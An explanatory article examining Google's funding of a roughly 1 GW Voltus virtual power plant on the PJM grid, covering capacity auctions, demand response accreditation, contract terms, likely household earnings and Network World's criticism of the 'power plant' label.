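# Criticism of Google's plan to pay PJM households and businesses to cut power use for its data centers

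## How the PJM grid pays for power at peak hours

On 22 October 2026 Google and the company Voltus announced a virtual power plant of about 1 gigawatt (GW) on PJM Interconnection, the largest power grid in the United States. Google funds the programme, and Voltus signs up homes and businesses and pays them to cut their demand or draw on batteries when supply is tight. Network World, a trade magazine, wrote that this is "really just paying people to turn off their appliances". Planetizen, a planning news site, wrote in a headline that Google "seeks autonomous control of thousands of homes' electricity".

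PJM, named for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, operates the high-voltage network and the wholesale power markets for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It owns no power plants. Organisations of its type date from rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power, wrote about 30 years ago. Until then, as the R Street Institute explained in *Low-Energy Fridays* (2026), a utility typically built plants for its own customers, and much of that equipment sat unused most of the time. Pooling many utilities into one market reduced this waste but could not eliminate it, because it comes from the way people use electricity.

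### Power, energy and the highest hours

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. An air conditioner that draws 3 kilowatts (kW) for two hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours of energy. Households pay mostly for energy, but grid planners have to plan for power because the grid stores little electricity and generation has to match demand from moment to moment.

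On a hot July afternoon, PJM's customers draw more than twice as much power as on a mild spring night, and the system needs enough plants and wires to meet the July demand. Some of those plants run for only a small part of the year. A plant that PJM needs only in the 50 highest-demand hours stands idle for the other 8,710. If customers could reliably use one megawatt (MW, or 1,000 kW) less in those 50 hours, PJM could do without one megawatt of that plant, and the customers would give up about 0.6% of the energy that a megawatt running all year supplies. The case for paying people to cut demand rests on this arithmetic, as does much of the interest in flexible data centers, since a data center adds to the peak only if it keeps running at full power through it.

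### What capacity is and how PJM prices it

In PJM's markets, a generator earns money for the energy it delivers each hour. It can also earn money for capacity, which means committing to be available when PJM calls on it. A plant that runs 50 hours a year would have trouble covering its costs from energy sales alone, and the capacity payment is meant to keep it in business.

PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction for a "delivery year", which runs from June to May. It forecasts the highest demand of that year, then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. Suppliers offer megawatts at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets a demand curve, which sets how much PJM will pay for each additional megawatt. Every seller it accepts gets the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. The auction is meant to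 take place about three years before the delivery year, but PJM has fallen behind schedule and held the latest one only about 23 months ahead.

PJM's July 2026 capacity auction closed at $325 per megawatt-day for 2028/29 (PJM, 2026). At that price, a supplier with one megawatt earns about $118,600 over the year for being available, before it sells any energy, and a supplier with one gigawatt earns about $119 million.

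The buyers are load-serving entities, the utilities and retailers that must secure enough capacity for their customers. They pay roughly in proportion to their customers' share of peak demand and recover the money through rates. In some states, price increases pass directly to consumers, according to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. Bills rise less steeply than the auction price because capacity is one part of wholesale cost, which is itself one part of a retail bill. Still, Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, an energy company, estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial site would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, the trade publication Utility Dive reported.

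The auction price rose about elevenfold in four delivery years, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The table shows the price alongside the reserves PJM wanted and got, with both reserves given as percentages above forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve target | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
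| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The last three prices were all at a cap that PJM set in coordination with FERC and the governors of its states. The small fall at the end reflects a lower cap, not an easing of the shortage. When PJM simulated the July auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 and the total value rose by $13.3 billion, but the auction obtained only about 77 MW more because suppliers had offered almost nothing beyond what was already bought. The simulation used the offers suppliers actually made, and PJM cautions that they might have offered differently without a cap.

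### Selling a cut in demand

Cutting demand by a megawatt at peak hours helps balance the grid as much as generating another megawatt. In demand response, customers agree in advance to use less power during "events", periods when the grid is short of power or prices are high, in exchange for payment. PJM accepts demand response alongside power plants in its capacity auction and pays both the same price per accredited megawatt.

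A household cannot sell its power cuts directly in the auction. PJM deals with registered market participants and trades in blocks of at least 100 kW, which might take a hundred homes cutting 1 kW each. The seller is usually an aggregator, such as Voltus, known in PJM's rules as a curtailment service provider. It enrols customers, signals them when to cut power, and passes on part of what it earns. Factories and office buildings can also sell through an aggregator. Since 2008 FERC has generally required grid operators to accept bids from aggregators unless the customers' state or local regulator forbids it.

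A virtual power plant is a broader form of demand response. Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) describes it as a pool of batteries, smart thermostats, heat pumps and similar equipment that can cut, shift or supply electricity under coordinated control. Heatmap cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of about 37.5 GW of this capacity in North America, across some 2,000 programmes. Unlike older demand response, a charged battery lets a house stop drawing from the grid while its air conditioner keeps running, and with the right connection the house can also send power back.

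PJM has no accreditation class specifically for virtual power plants. To earn capacity revenue from PJM today, they mostly have to offer their thermostats and switchable loads as demand response. PJM opened a separate route into the capacity market for small generators connected to local distribution lines, including those that feed power back, starting with the July 2026 auction, but it received no offers.

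#### Accreditation

PJM pays for a resource's accredited capacity, which is the number of megawatts it promises multiplied by a percentage for its type. The percentage is based on how much that type contributes in the hours when the system is most likely to run short. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* (the initials stand for "effective load carrying capability") lists demand response at 90%. Only nuclear plants, at 96%, and utility diesel generators, at 92%, rate higher. Coal gets 84%, an ordinary single-fuel gas turbine 59%, a battery that can discharge for four hours 57%, and solar panels that track the sun 7%.

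These numbers surprise people who expect a gas turbine to be more dependable than a thermostat programme. The demand response rating is an estimate for the whole class, based on assumptions about which hours are risky and which other plants will exist by then. It does not guarantee that nine in ten promised cuts will arrive; the operating record shows how many do. The rating also changes from year to year. For 2026/27, suppliers offered 8,020 MW of demand response and PJM counted 5,531 MW, or 69%. For the following year, they offered 7,938 MW and PJM counted 7,299 MW, or 92%. PJM (2026) warns that ratings for later years will probably differ from its preliminary figures, because it recalculates them for each auction with a new mix of resources.

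#### Baselines and penalties

Unlike a power plant's output, a customer's cut in power use can't be metered directly. It is calculated by subtracting the customer's metered use from a baseline, which is an estimate of what the customer would have used if nobody had asked for a cut. A common method of setting the baseline averages the customer's use in the same hours of recent similar days and adjusts for the weather. If a house has a baseline of 4 kW between five and six in the evening, and its meter records 2.5 kW when it is asked to cut use in that hour, the house has provided 1.5 kW.

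This method can misjudge how much a customer cut. A family that happens to be away during the event appears to have made a large cut. A business can raise its baseline by using more power than it needs on the days that are averaged, then get paid for returning to normal use. A baseline drawn from mild days will be too low for a heat wave, so customers who did turn things off may get credit for less than they gave up. Accidental errors partly cancel across thousands of customers, but an error in the method that pushes everyone's estimate the same way does not.

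A capacity seller that falls short of its commitment during a PJM emergency owes a penalty that grows with the missing megawatts and the length of the shortfall. This applies to demand response as well as to generators. If a year passes without an emergency, the aggregator must still demonstrate its cuts in a test and pay for any deficit. PJM charges the aggregator because the aggregator made the commitment. A household's own agreement with the aggregator determines whether the household loses anything by ignoring a signal.

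Demand response supplied 7,017 accredited megawatts in the July auction, about 5% of the total. According to *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* (Howland, 2026), demand response revenue in PJM rose 240% in 2025, to $523.6 million, and 88% of that went to emergency demand response, which stands by for a shortage. Suppliers offered 9,321 nominal megawatts for 2024/25, when capacity prices were very low, but only 7,714 MW for 2028/29, at eleven times the price. So far, higher payments alone have evidently not been enough to bring in new customers.

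### A shortage of disputed size

The July auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, and the auction before it fell about 6,500 MW short. These were the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the region as a whole missed the target. PJM would still have a reserve of 14.7%, so the shortfall does not mean that blackouts are coming in 2028, but PJM says it would run with slimmer reserves and more risk. The July auction brought in only 525 MW from new and enlarged power plants, in a year when the requirement rose by about 3,600 MW.

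PJM attributes the gap to large new loads, which are mostly data centers. At the end of 2025, its demand record was still the roughly 165,600 MW set in summer 2006. PJM forecasts a peak of 165,954 MW for 2028/29. Its *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) give a peak of 171,916 MW for 2029/30, nearly 6,000 MW higher. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM estimates data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. That increase equals about two-fifths of the total peak PJM forecasts for 2029/30.

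It is uncertain how much of this will be built. PJM finalised its current forecast early in 2026 from work done in 2025, and news since then suggests the total will be lower. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's advocate for utility customers, told PJM in August that the forecast may be materially overstated. It cited Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington and had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in about half a year. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead threatens reliability and could cost consumers billions unnecessarily. PJM has scheduled that auction, for 2029/30, for December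 2026, with a price cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day.

The capacity market may not last in its present form. PJM concluded in May 2026 that the current design cannot secure enough supply, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), citing the auction's commitment to a price for only one year. That gives little assurance to a developer deciding whether to build a plant that will run for decades. As a stopgap, PJM (2026) wants to hold a one-time "backstop" purchase from March 2027, with contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. It would charge the cost to the large loads behind the shortfall. Private contracts for qualifying capacity would reduce the amount PJM buys.

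PJM first planned to buy about 6,800 MW this way. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the figure could fall to as little as 630 MW. If the full gigawatt in Google's programme qualified as demand response at the current 90%, PJM would count it as 900 MW, about 13% of the July shortfall but more than a 630 MW purchase.

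## The contract between Google and Voltus

Load-serving entities normally pay for demand response in PJM. Under its contract with Voltus, Google pays instead, and the cuts should cover part of the capacity that its own data center growth requires. Voltus, a California company, has worked in demand response for nearly a decade and manages more than 9 GW across the United States, according to St. John (2026) in *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*.

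### From a product launch to a gigawatt

Voltus launched Bring Your Own Capacity on 30 September 2025. Voltus (2025) advertised it as a way to get data centers approved and built years sooner, because the developer would bring capacity to the utility. Google had no part in the launch. The first partner was Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which develops sites for gigawatt-scale data centers. St. John reported that autumn, in *Can crowdsourcing help solve the data-center power crunch?*, that Cloverleaf's chief commercial officer, Brian Janous, thinks developers would pay more than today's inflated market prices to connect sooner.

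*It's BYOCapacity, not BYOGeneration* (Wang, 2026) summarises a client event at which Dana Guernsey, the chief executive of Voltus, described the process. Voltus first identifies what is delaying the data center and how much flexible load is nearby. It then checks whether the region has rules for accrediting capacity, as PJM does. Finally, it assembles the batteries, thermostats and business loads, submits them for accreditation, and transfers the accredited capacity to the data center or its utility.

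The initial check can rule out a project. If a region is short of capacity, a cut in demand almost anywhere in it helps, but paying homes 200 miles away to use less power won't relieve an overloaded substation next to the data center. When St. John raised this limit with her, Guernsey agreed that the product works only where capacity is the problem.

Google became the first named customer on 2 June 2026. Under a three-year agreement, Voltus would gather up to 100 MW "each year" from homes and businesses in PJM (Voltus, 2026). Google's *We've signed a first-of-its-kind agreement with Voltus* gives the total as up to 100 MW, so "each year" probably means the same 100 MW in each of the three years, rather than 300 MW by the end. Latitude Media reported that, according to the companies, no operator of very large data centers had directly funded a virtual power plant before.

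Reports of the October expansion give different totals. Pattanaik (2026), in *Google and Voltus expand virtual power plant to 1GW in PJM*, gives a total of 1 GW, which would include June's 100 MW. Stan (2026), in *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM*, reports the companies' announcement and writes that the deal adds 1,070 MW to the 100 MW from June. Heatmap also describes "another" gigawatt, while Howland's headline figure of more than 1 GW fits either version. Google's own description, a tenfold expansion, is too imprecise to show which is correct. Stan's account is the most exact and the other reports mostly agree with it, so the two agreements together come to 1,170 MW.

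The June release specifies accredited capacity, but the October reports don't say whether the 1,070 MW is accredited or nominal. PJM currently accredits demand response at 90% of its nominal capacity. If the 1,070 MW is accredited, Voltus has to enrol about 1,190 MW of cuts. If it is nominal, PJM would count only about 960 MW. Either way, the deal is large for this market, since 1,070 MW is about a seventh of the demand response that suppliers offered in the July auction.

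### One event, step by step

The companies have published only an outline of how they will run events. The example below follows that outline and usual demand response practice, but its numbers are invented.

Suppose two large power plants fail at four o'clock on a hot July afternoon. PJM's reserves run low, and it instructs aggregators to reduce demand from five until eight. Voltus's software selects enrolled sites in the affected area and sends each one a signal. No published description gives Google a role in this sequence. Google pays for the capacity to be available, and grid conditions determine when Voltus uses it.

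One house has a 12 kWh battery and is drawing 3 kW from the grid. At five o'clock the battery takes over the whole load, and by eight it has supplied 9 kWh. The air conditioning stays on, and the family gives up only some of its backup power, which would matter if a storm cut the lines that night. The battery may be able to deliver 5 kW, sending the extra 2 kW to the neighbourhood, but demand response generally gives credit only for bringing a home's own use down to zero.

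In another house, the signal raises the thermostat setting from 74 to 77 degrees Fahrenheit. The air conditioner stops until the house has warmed to 77, then runs in short bursts to hold it there, so the cut in power use is largest in the first hour and then shrinks. At eight the setting returns to 74 and the air conditioner runs heavily to cool the house again, which moves part of the demand to later in the evening. An aggregator can reduce both effects by cooling houses in advance or by adjusting thermostats in groups at different times.

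A factory might postpone a furnace batch or slow a production line, and a cold store can switch off its compressors for a while because frozen goods warm slowly. Some sites have automatic controls, while at others a manager gets an alert and decides which machines to stop.

Voltus promises that the individual adjustments "go unnoticed by the end user". That is plausible for the battery, but less so for a thermostat three hours into a heat wave. A factory manager will certainly notice a stopped production line, though the manager has presumably agreed to it in return for payment.

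After the event, Voltus measures each site's cut against its baseline. The battery home, with a baseline of 3 kW and a reading of zero, has provided 3 kW. The thermostat home might provide an average of 1 kW over the three hours. If the factory normally uses 2,000 kW and came down to 1,500, it has provided 500 kW, as much as 500 thermostat homes. Voltus compares the total with what it promised, so a factory that does better than expected can make up for homes where someone turned the air conditioning back on.

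Capacity payments are for being available to cut power use, so they mostly do not depend on whether a cut is requested. Voltus passes the money on through direct payments and bill savings, Stan reported.

### Where the money and the capacity go

Under Bring Your Own Capacity, Google pays Voltus a negotiated price and Voltus pays the participants. At the launch, Latitude Media described this as selling capacity outside the market at a higher value.

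Voltus delivers the capacity to a third party, the load-serving entity that supplies the data center. Suppose a Google data center adds 100 MW to a utility's peak. The utility has to secure those 100 MW plus a reserve, and if it can't, it may tell Google to wait until somebody builds a power plant. If Voltus provides 100 MW of accredited capacity, the utility has most of what it needs. The data center draws its electricity from the same grid as everyone else, and the participants' cuts make room for it at the peak.

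Google made a similar deal for a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It agreed to transfer accredited capacity to the utility, Indiana Michigan Power, from renewable projects Google already had under contract, which reduced the capacity the utility had to find for the site. Guernsey cited the deal to Latitude Media as a precedent but acknowledged that its structure differs from that of the Voltus contract.

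The transfer to the utility is also the least settled part of the arrangement. Johannes Pfeifenberger, a grid-planning expert at the consultancy The Brattle Group, told St. John in 2025 that grid operators would have to restructure their rules before a virtual power plant could directly reduce a particular data center's impact on the system. He considered PJM's efforts a work in progress. Guernsey said that utilities had traditionally seen demand response companies as "eating their lunch", since a utility earns its return by building things. She thinks the pressure to connect data centers has changed the utilities' minds.

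#### A contract modelled on wind and solar

The agreement is modeled on the power purchase agreement, the contract used to finance much of the wind and solar power in the United States. A buyer promises to pay for a project's output over many years, and the developer borrows against that promise to build the project. In *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race*, Trabish (2026) reported that Guernsey compared the new capacity contracts to these agreements, which she said "revolutionized" large solar and wind projects.

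Caroline Golin, who used to run Google's global energy work, made the same comparison from the buyer's side on a podcast that Latitude Media quotes. She said that when Google looked for flexible capacity in PJM, Voltus was the only provider willing to take on the accreditation risk, and its contract looked like every other power purchase agreement Google had signed. The other providers, she said, wanted Google to help recruit customers.

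Accreditation risk is the risk that PJM will count a resource for less than the seller expected. When PJM's figure for demand response rose from 69% to 92% in a year, the enrolled cuts an aggregator needed to deliver 100 accredited megawatts fell from 145 MW to 109 MW, even though customers behaved no differently. According to Golin, Voltus carries this risk. That protects Google, but it could become expensive for Voltus over a contract of more than ten years.

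The comparison with a wind farm is limited because a wind farm has one owner and its turbines stay in place. Voltus has to assemble its capacity from households and businesses, and replace what it loses throughout the contract as people move, businesses close, and equipment wears out.

### The published terms

#### Commitments through 2040

Voltus is asking participants to commit to cutting their use or supplying battery power through 2040, Guernsey told St. John. That is an unusually long commitment. Auction prices are set a year at a time, so a business that buys a battery to earn capacity payments can't know what it will earn in the battery's fifth year. If it had a contract through 2040, it could use the expected income to apply for a bank loan. Batteries are a growing part of Voltus's plans, and in June 2026 it bought a battery start-up, Brightfield AI.

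Google benefits as well, because a utility or state regulator planning for a data center will want to know whether the capacity supporting it will still be available in 2035.

The long commitment might also bring in the new customers that higher auction prices have not. Guernsey argues that data center companies can provide a lasting price signal, which the auction doesn't. The argument is plausible but untested on this scale. It is also stronger for a warehouse deciding whether to buy a large battery than for a family that already owns a smart thermostat. The family has little to finance and may sell the house years before 2040. The term is long even for batteries. Home batteries commonly carry ten-year warranties, so one installed in 2027 would be out of warranty for the last three years.

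#### The build-up

The first phase, the 100 MW from June, is due to start operating in 2027. Guernsey told Heatmap that customers have already offered more than this phase requires. The rest should follow over three or four years, though St. John notes that Google has given no timeline for the full gigawatt.

To add 1,070 MW in three or four years, Voltus would need to add roughly 270 to 360 MW a year in PJM. In October 2025, Guernsey said that Voltus was growing by about a gigawatt a year across North America, and that it usually told data center developers asking about a particular territory to expect a couple of hundred megawatts by 2027 or 2028. PJM contains many utility territories, so the plan is consistent with those figures. Still, Voltus would have to devote about a third of that growth to one customer on one grid, and Guernsey says the contracted gigawatt is additional to what Voltus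 already bids into PJM's capacity market. The company's growth has been speeding up. It had more than 7.5 GW under management in October 2025 and more than 9 GW a year later, and in October 2026 it raised $225 million towards a target of 20 GW by 2030.

#### No diesel generators

Google requires all of the capacity to be carbon-free, according to Guernsey, which rules out fossil-fuelled backup generators and other emitting equipment. Some businesses, such as hospitals and factories, deliver demand response by running diesel generators during an event and carrying on as before. This looks like a cut in demand to PJM and relieves the grid just as well, but the electricity comes from a dirtier, on-site source. Excluding these generators removes some of the capacity that is easiest to recruit, since the owners have already bought the equipment and give up nothing during an event. Voltus therefore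 has to find customers who will use less electricity or who have batteries.

The condition covers only the equipment in the programme. A battery that charges overnight from PJM's grid stores power that comes partly from gas and coal. The condition also doesn't apply to Google's other power supplies, and St. John points out that the company has not shied away from utility plans to build gigawatts of fossil-fuelled generation for data centers. The companies haven't explained how Voltus will check that a participating factory leaves its generator off.

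### Home batteries from Sunrun

Voltus built its business on commercial and industrial customers, and it is reaching households largely through other companies. In February 2026 it signed a partnership with Octopus Energy's American arm to bring in groups of household devices in PJM and other markets. In August, Sunrun (2026), the largest provider of home batteries in the United States, agreed to supply capacity for Voltus's Bring Your Own Capacity programmes. Sunrun will draw it from "a portion of its thousands" of solar-and-battery systems in PJM and in MISO, the neighbouring grid that covers much of the Midwest.

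The announcement, which CleanTechnica's *Sunrun to Supply Voltus with Energy Capacity for AI Hyperscaler Agreements* (2026) reprints in full, doesn't give the capacity in megawatts or name Google. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *US data centre power goes distributed*, linked the deal to Google by calling Voltus a "Google supplier" in the headline. That inference is reasonable for PJM, because Google is the only data center company that Voltus has publicly signed up for the product. But Sunrun has not said that its batteries will serve the Google contract.

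Sunrun's contribution is probably small. If it supplied 10,000 batteries in PJM and each delivered 5 kW, they would provide 50 MW, less than 5% of the October expansion. The agreement matters more for how households would be paid. Sunrun sells many of its systems as subscriptions with no upfront cost, and the household deals with Sunrun, so Google's money would pass through both Voltus and Sunrun before any of it reached the home.

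### What a home could earn

The companies haven't published the rates in the contract, but PJM's auction price gives a starting point. Multiplying a price in dollars per megawatt-day by 365 days and dividing by 1,000 converts it into dollars per kilowatt-year. The latest price, for 2028/29, is $325:

$325 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = about $119 per kW per year

That is the value of an accredited kilowatt. At the current 90% rating, a kilowatt that a household actually cuts is worth about $107. Voltus takes a share of that and doesn't disclose how much. The table applies two assumed shares to the sites from the example event.

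| Site | Cut | Value at auction price | If Voltus keeps 30% | If Voltus keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home with a thermostat | 1 kW | $107 a year | $75 | $53 |
| Home with a battery | 3 kW | $320 a year | $224 | $160 |
| Factory | 500 kW | $53,400 a year | $37,400 | $26,700 |

For the thermostat home, this comes to between $4 and $6 a month after Voltus's share. That is fair pay for a few warm evenings, but too little to make much difference to a household budget. The battery home earns more, but not enough to pay for a battery, which costs thousands of dollars. The factory's payment could justify a manager's time, and signing one factory takes Voltus far less effort than signing 500 homes. On these numbers, an aggregator in a hurry would sign up businesses first.

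The real rates may well be higher. Voltus sells to data center companies because they will pay more than the market does, and a cap holds down the auction price. PJM simulated a price of $554.72 without the cap. At that price, the thermostat home's kilowatt would be worth about $182 a year and the battery home's three kilowatts about $547, before Voltus's share. A better price from Google might not reach the participants, because the published terms don't require Voltus to pass on a fixed proportion.

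If the 1,070 MW is accredited capacity, then by the same arithmetic Google might be paying about $127 million a year at the auction price, or about $217 million at the uncapped price. These are estimates from PJM's prices, and the actual contract amount could be noticeably different.

In both announcements, the companies cite a Brattle Group analysis which found that American consumers could save more than $100 billion over ten years through better use of the existing grid. That figure covers virtual power plants and similar measures across the whole country, so it doesn't show how much this contract would save PJM's customers.

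### What the companies have not disclosed

Google and Voltus have not disclosed the price or Voltus's share of it, which is the most obvious gap in the public information about the contract. Large energy buyers usually keep prices confidential, and Google would weaken its position with other suppliers by publishing this one. But without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money reaches the "local communities" that both companies mention in their announcements.

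Google and Voltus have also not said how much of the capacity will come from homes and how much from businesses. Headlines and press releases emphasize thermostats and home batteries, but a gigawatt made up mainly of factories, warehouses and shops would be consistent with everything the companies have announced. The contract's effect on ordinary households depends more on this split than on the total.

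Google and Voltus also haven't published the terms for participants. A household deciding whether to join would want to know how often Voltus can call an event, how long it can last, how far the thermostat can move, and whether overriding an adjustment costs anything. It would also want to know what "through 2040" means for someone who wants to leave in 2029. Guernsey's description implies a firm commitment, which makes sense for a business with a financed battery. Voltus could offer households a looser commitment and replace those who drop out, but it hasn't said whether it will.

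Google hasn't named the data centers the capacity will serve or the utilities that will receive it, so outsiders can't check whether the cuts take place in the part of PJM where Google is adding demand. They also can't check whether a utility has agreed to connect a data center sooner because of the cuts.

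## Network World's objection that this is not a power plant

Maxwell Cooter's *Google will pay you to use less power* (2026) is a five-paragraph news brief that Computerworld published first and Network World carried on 23 October, the day after the announcement. The criticism is in the subheading, which says that Google calls the project a virtual power plant but is "really just paying people to turn off their appliances" so that "others can use that electricity instead". The words "really just" imply that the name is inflated. Editors often write subheadings, so the phrase may not be Cooter's own.

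The body of the article is nearly all description. Cooter explains that the plant generates no electricity and pools flexible capacity for times of peak demand. Some of that capacity comes from batteries and the rest from what he calls load-shedding, which means asking customers to temporarily shut down industrial processes or adjusting tens of thousands of thermostats at once. Grid operators usually use that term for forced blackouts, which he doesn't mean. He adds that Voltus recruits partly through electricity resellers, offering them incentives they can pass on to their customers.

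The only judgement in the body of the brief is that the deal is "a PR coup for Google". Cooter reasons that demand from data centers is pushing up prices and straining local networks, so Google benefits from announcing that it will pay the public. That could be true whether or not the programme works, and whatever its effect on other people's bills.

The subheading makes three claims: that the programme generates nothing, that it consists of switched-off appliances, and that other users get the electricity the participants give up. One of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

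### Capacity without generation

The programme generates no electricity. A battery only returns electricity it stored earlier, and a thermostat only reduces how much power an air conditioner uses. Some homes with batteries also have solar panels, but those would produce the same power without Google's money. Voltus calls the result a "decentralized power plant", which is a claim about what the devices can do for the grid rather than how they do it.

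PJM uses the terms more loosely than Voltus does. It announced 138,318 MW of "generation resources" in the headline of its press release on the July auction, although that total includes demand response. This imprecision does little harm in a capacity auction because of how planners measure a shortage.

Suppose PJM's customers want 160,000 MW at six o'clock on a July evening and the available plants can deliver only 159,000 MW. The gap would close if a new plant supplied 1,000 MW or if customers used 1,000 MW less, and nobody would lose power. Cutting use has a small advantage because some of a distant plant's output is lost in the wires.

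This only works if the cut is reliable, and PJM has a method for comparing it with a power plant, set out in PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043*. PJM simulates the grid under many combinations of weather, demand and plant breakdowns. It then adds up the electricity that customers wanted and the grid could not supply, averages it, and calls the result expected unserved energy. Next it adds a small amount of one type of resource and measures how far the unserved energy falls. The yardstick is "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never fails:

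Rating = fall in unserved energy from the resource ÷ fall from the same megawatts of perfect capacity

In PJM's example, the grid is 1,000 MW short in one hour, and 100 MW of perfect capacity reduces the shortage to 900 MW. A resource that reduced shortages 91% as much across all the simulated conditions would be rated 91%. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* gives demand response that rating, in the same list as nuclear and coal, and gives ordinary gas turbines 67%. By this measure, 1,000 MW of promised cuts improves reliability as much as about 1,360 MW of gas turbines.

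The rating does not depend on how much electricity a resource generates during the rest of the year. If "power plant" means something that keeps the grid supplied in its worst hours, the programme qualifies to the extent that Voltus can deliver the cuts.

#### Where a cut stops being equal to a plant

A gas turbine with enough fuel can run all night and through the next day. A 12 kWh battery powering a house that draws 3 kW is empty after four hours, and the reduction from adjusting a thermostat shrinks as the house warms. How much this matters depends on how long shortages last. They tend to be short in summer, because demand falls in the evening, but can continue for many hours in winter, when demand stays high through the night and cold weather keeps broken plants out of service.

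PJM expects its shortages to move into winter, with almost no summer risk left by 2032/33. It also assumes that demand response can cut less power use in winter, partly because air conditioners are already off.

Demand response also differs from a generator during a multi-day cold spell. In the simulation, batteries across the grid run out by the end of the first day. If demand stays high overnight, they can't recharge before the second day. A generator that runs between two and five in the morning can recharge them, which reduces the next day's shortage. PJM doesn't assume that anyone will call on demand response at night to free up power for charging batteries. This hardly matters at the start of its forecast, because more than 80% of the benefit from perfect capacity comes during the hours of shortage themselves. That share drops steeply later, as PJM relies more on batteries.

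The table gives the resulting ratings from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*, which covers delivery years through 2042/43. PJM treats the values after 2029/30 as indicative only.

| Resource | 2028/29 | 2032/33 | 2036/37 | 2039/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Demand response | 91% | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| Gas turbine, single fuel | 67% | 60% | 64% | 69% |
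| Four-hour battery | 59% | 30% | 22% | 21% |

Voltus is asking customers to commit through 2040, so most of this decline falls within the contract. If the 1,070 MW is accredited capacity, a fall in the rating from 90% to 75% would raise the nominal cuts Voltus needs by about 240 MW, to 1,430 MW. Even so, demand response is rated above the single-fuel gas turbine in every year of the forecast. These numbers therefore give only limited support to the criticism that the programme is a poor substitute for a plant at the peak.

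Home batteries are less reliable than their demand response rating suggests. A household battery that enters the market as demand response gets the rating for that class, which is well above the rating for a four-hour battery connected directly to the grid, although both run out in a long cold spell. An aggregator can make the charge last longer by promising fewer kilowatts per home, but then it needs more homes.

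Part of the equivalence also comes from PJM's rules. Through 2026/27, demand response had to be available only within a set window of hours. PJM removed the window from 2027/28, so customers must be available to cut power at any hour, including winter nights. It also updated its assumptions about winter performance. These changes help explain why the rating rose from 69% to 92%. The round-the-clock obligation justifies a higher rating only if customers respond during the added hours.

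#### The market monitor's preference for new generation

PJM's independent market monitor has a more demanding standard than Network World's. In a passage that the website Legalectric quotes, the monitor proposes that large new data centers wait in a queue until there is enough capacity to serve them. Alternatively, a data center that doesn't bring its own new generation would have to accept power cuts before existing demand response customers do. The monitor expects this to give developers a strong incentive to build power plants.

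Google's contract with Voltus would fail that test even if customers made every promised cut, because it adds no generator. The test seems too strict for a short summer peak, when a cut does the same job as a new plant and nothing has to be built first. It makes more sense as data centers multiply. They run day and night, so each one raises demand in every hour, and the grid spends more hours near its limit. Aggregators then have to ask for longer or more frequent cuts from customers who have already agreed to the easiest ones. Cuts can therefore cover a region's first few gigawatts of growth more easily than its next thirty.

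### What participants do during an event

Most demand response in PJM comes from equipment much larger than the household devices that the word "appliances" suggests. *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) lists 8,821 MW of load management, the kind of demand response that stands by for emergencies, at 20,883 locations. That averages about 420 kW per location, several hundred times what one thermostat can save. In East Kentucky Power Cooperative's territory, 21 locations account for 350 MW, or nearly 17 MW each, which is the scale of heavy industry.

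Voltus could assemble 1,070 MW from about 2,500 sites of average size. With thermostats alone, at 1 kW each, it would need more than a million homes. If Cooter's "tens of thousands" of thermostats meant 50,000, they would provide about 50 MW, less than 5% of the total. Google and Voltus haven't disclosed their mix of homes and businesses, and they may recruit more households than is usual in PJM, but home appliances are very unlikely to provide most of the gigawatt.

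"Turn off" is also only one of the ways to cut demand, and the others ask different things of the customer.

| Method | Effect on the customer during an event | Use before or afterwards | Energy used overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Goes without the light, machine or cooling | None, unless the work is made up later | Falls |
| Pre-cooling | House starts cool and warms slowly | Higher before the event | Roughly unchanged |
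| Shifting | A furnace batch or car charge waits | Higher afterwards | Roughly unchanged |
| Battery discharge | Notices little or nothing | Higher while the battery recharges | Rises slightly |

Pre-cooling shows that the time an air conditioner spends off is a poor measure of a household's discomfort. Suppose an air conditioner that normally keeps a house at 74 degrees Fahrenheit cools it to 71 during the afternoon, then stops at five o'clock. The house might reach 77 only near the end of the event. The air conditioner is off for longer than it would be if the household simply changed the thermostat setting, yet the family is more comfortable. In a badly insulated house, the cool air may be gone within an hour, and pre-cooling then differs little from switching off.

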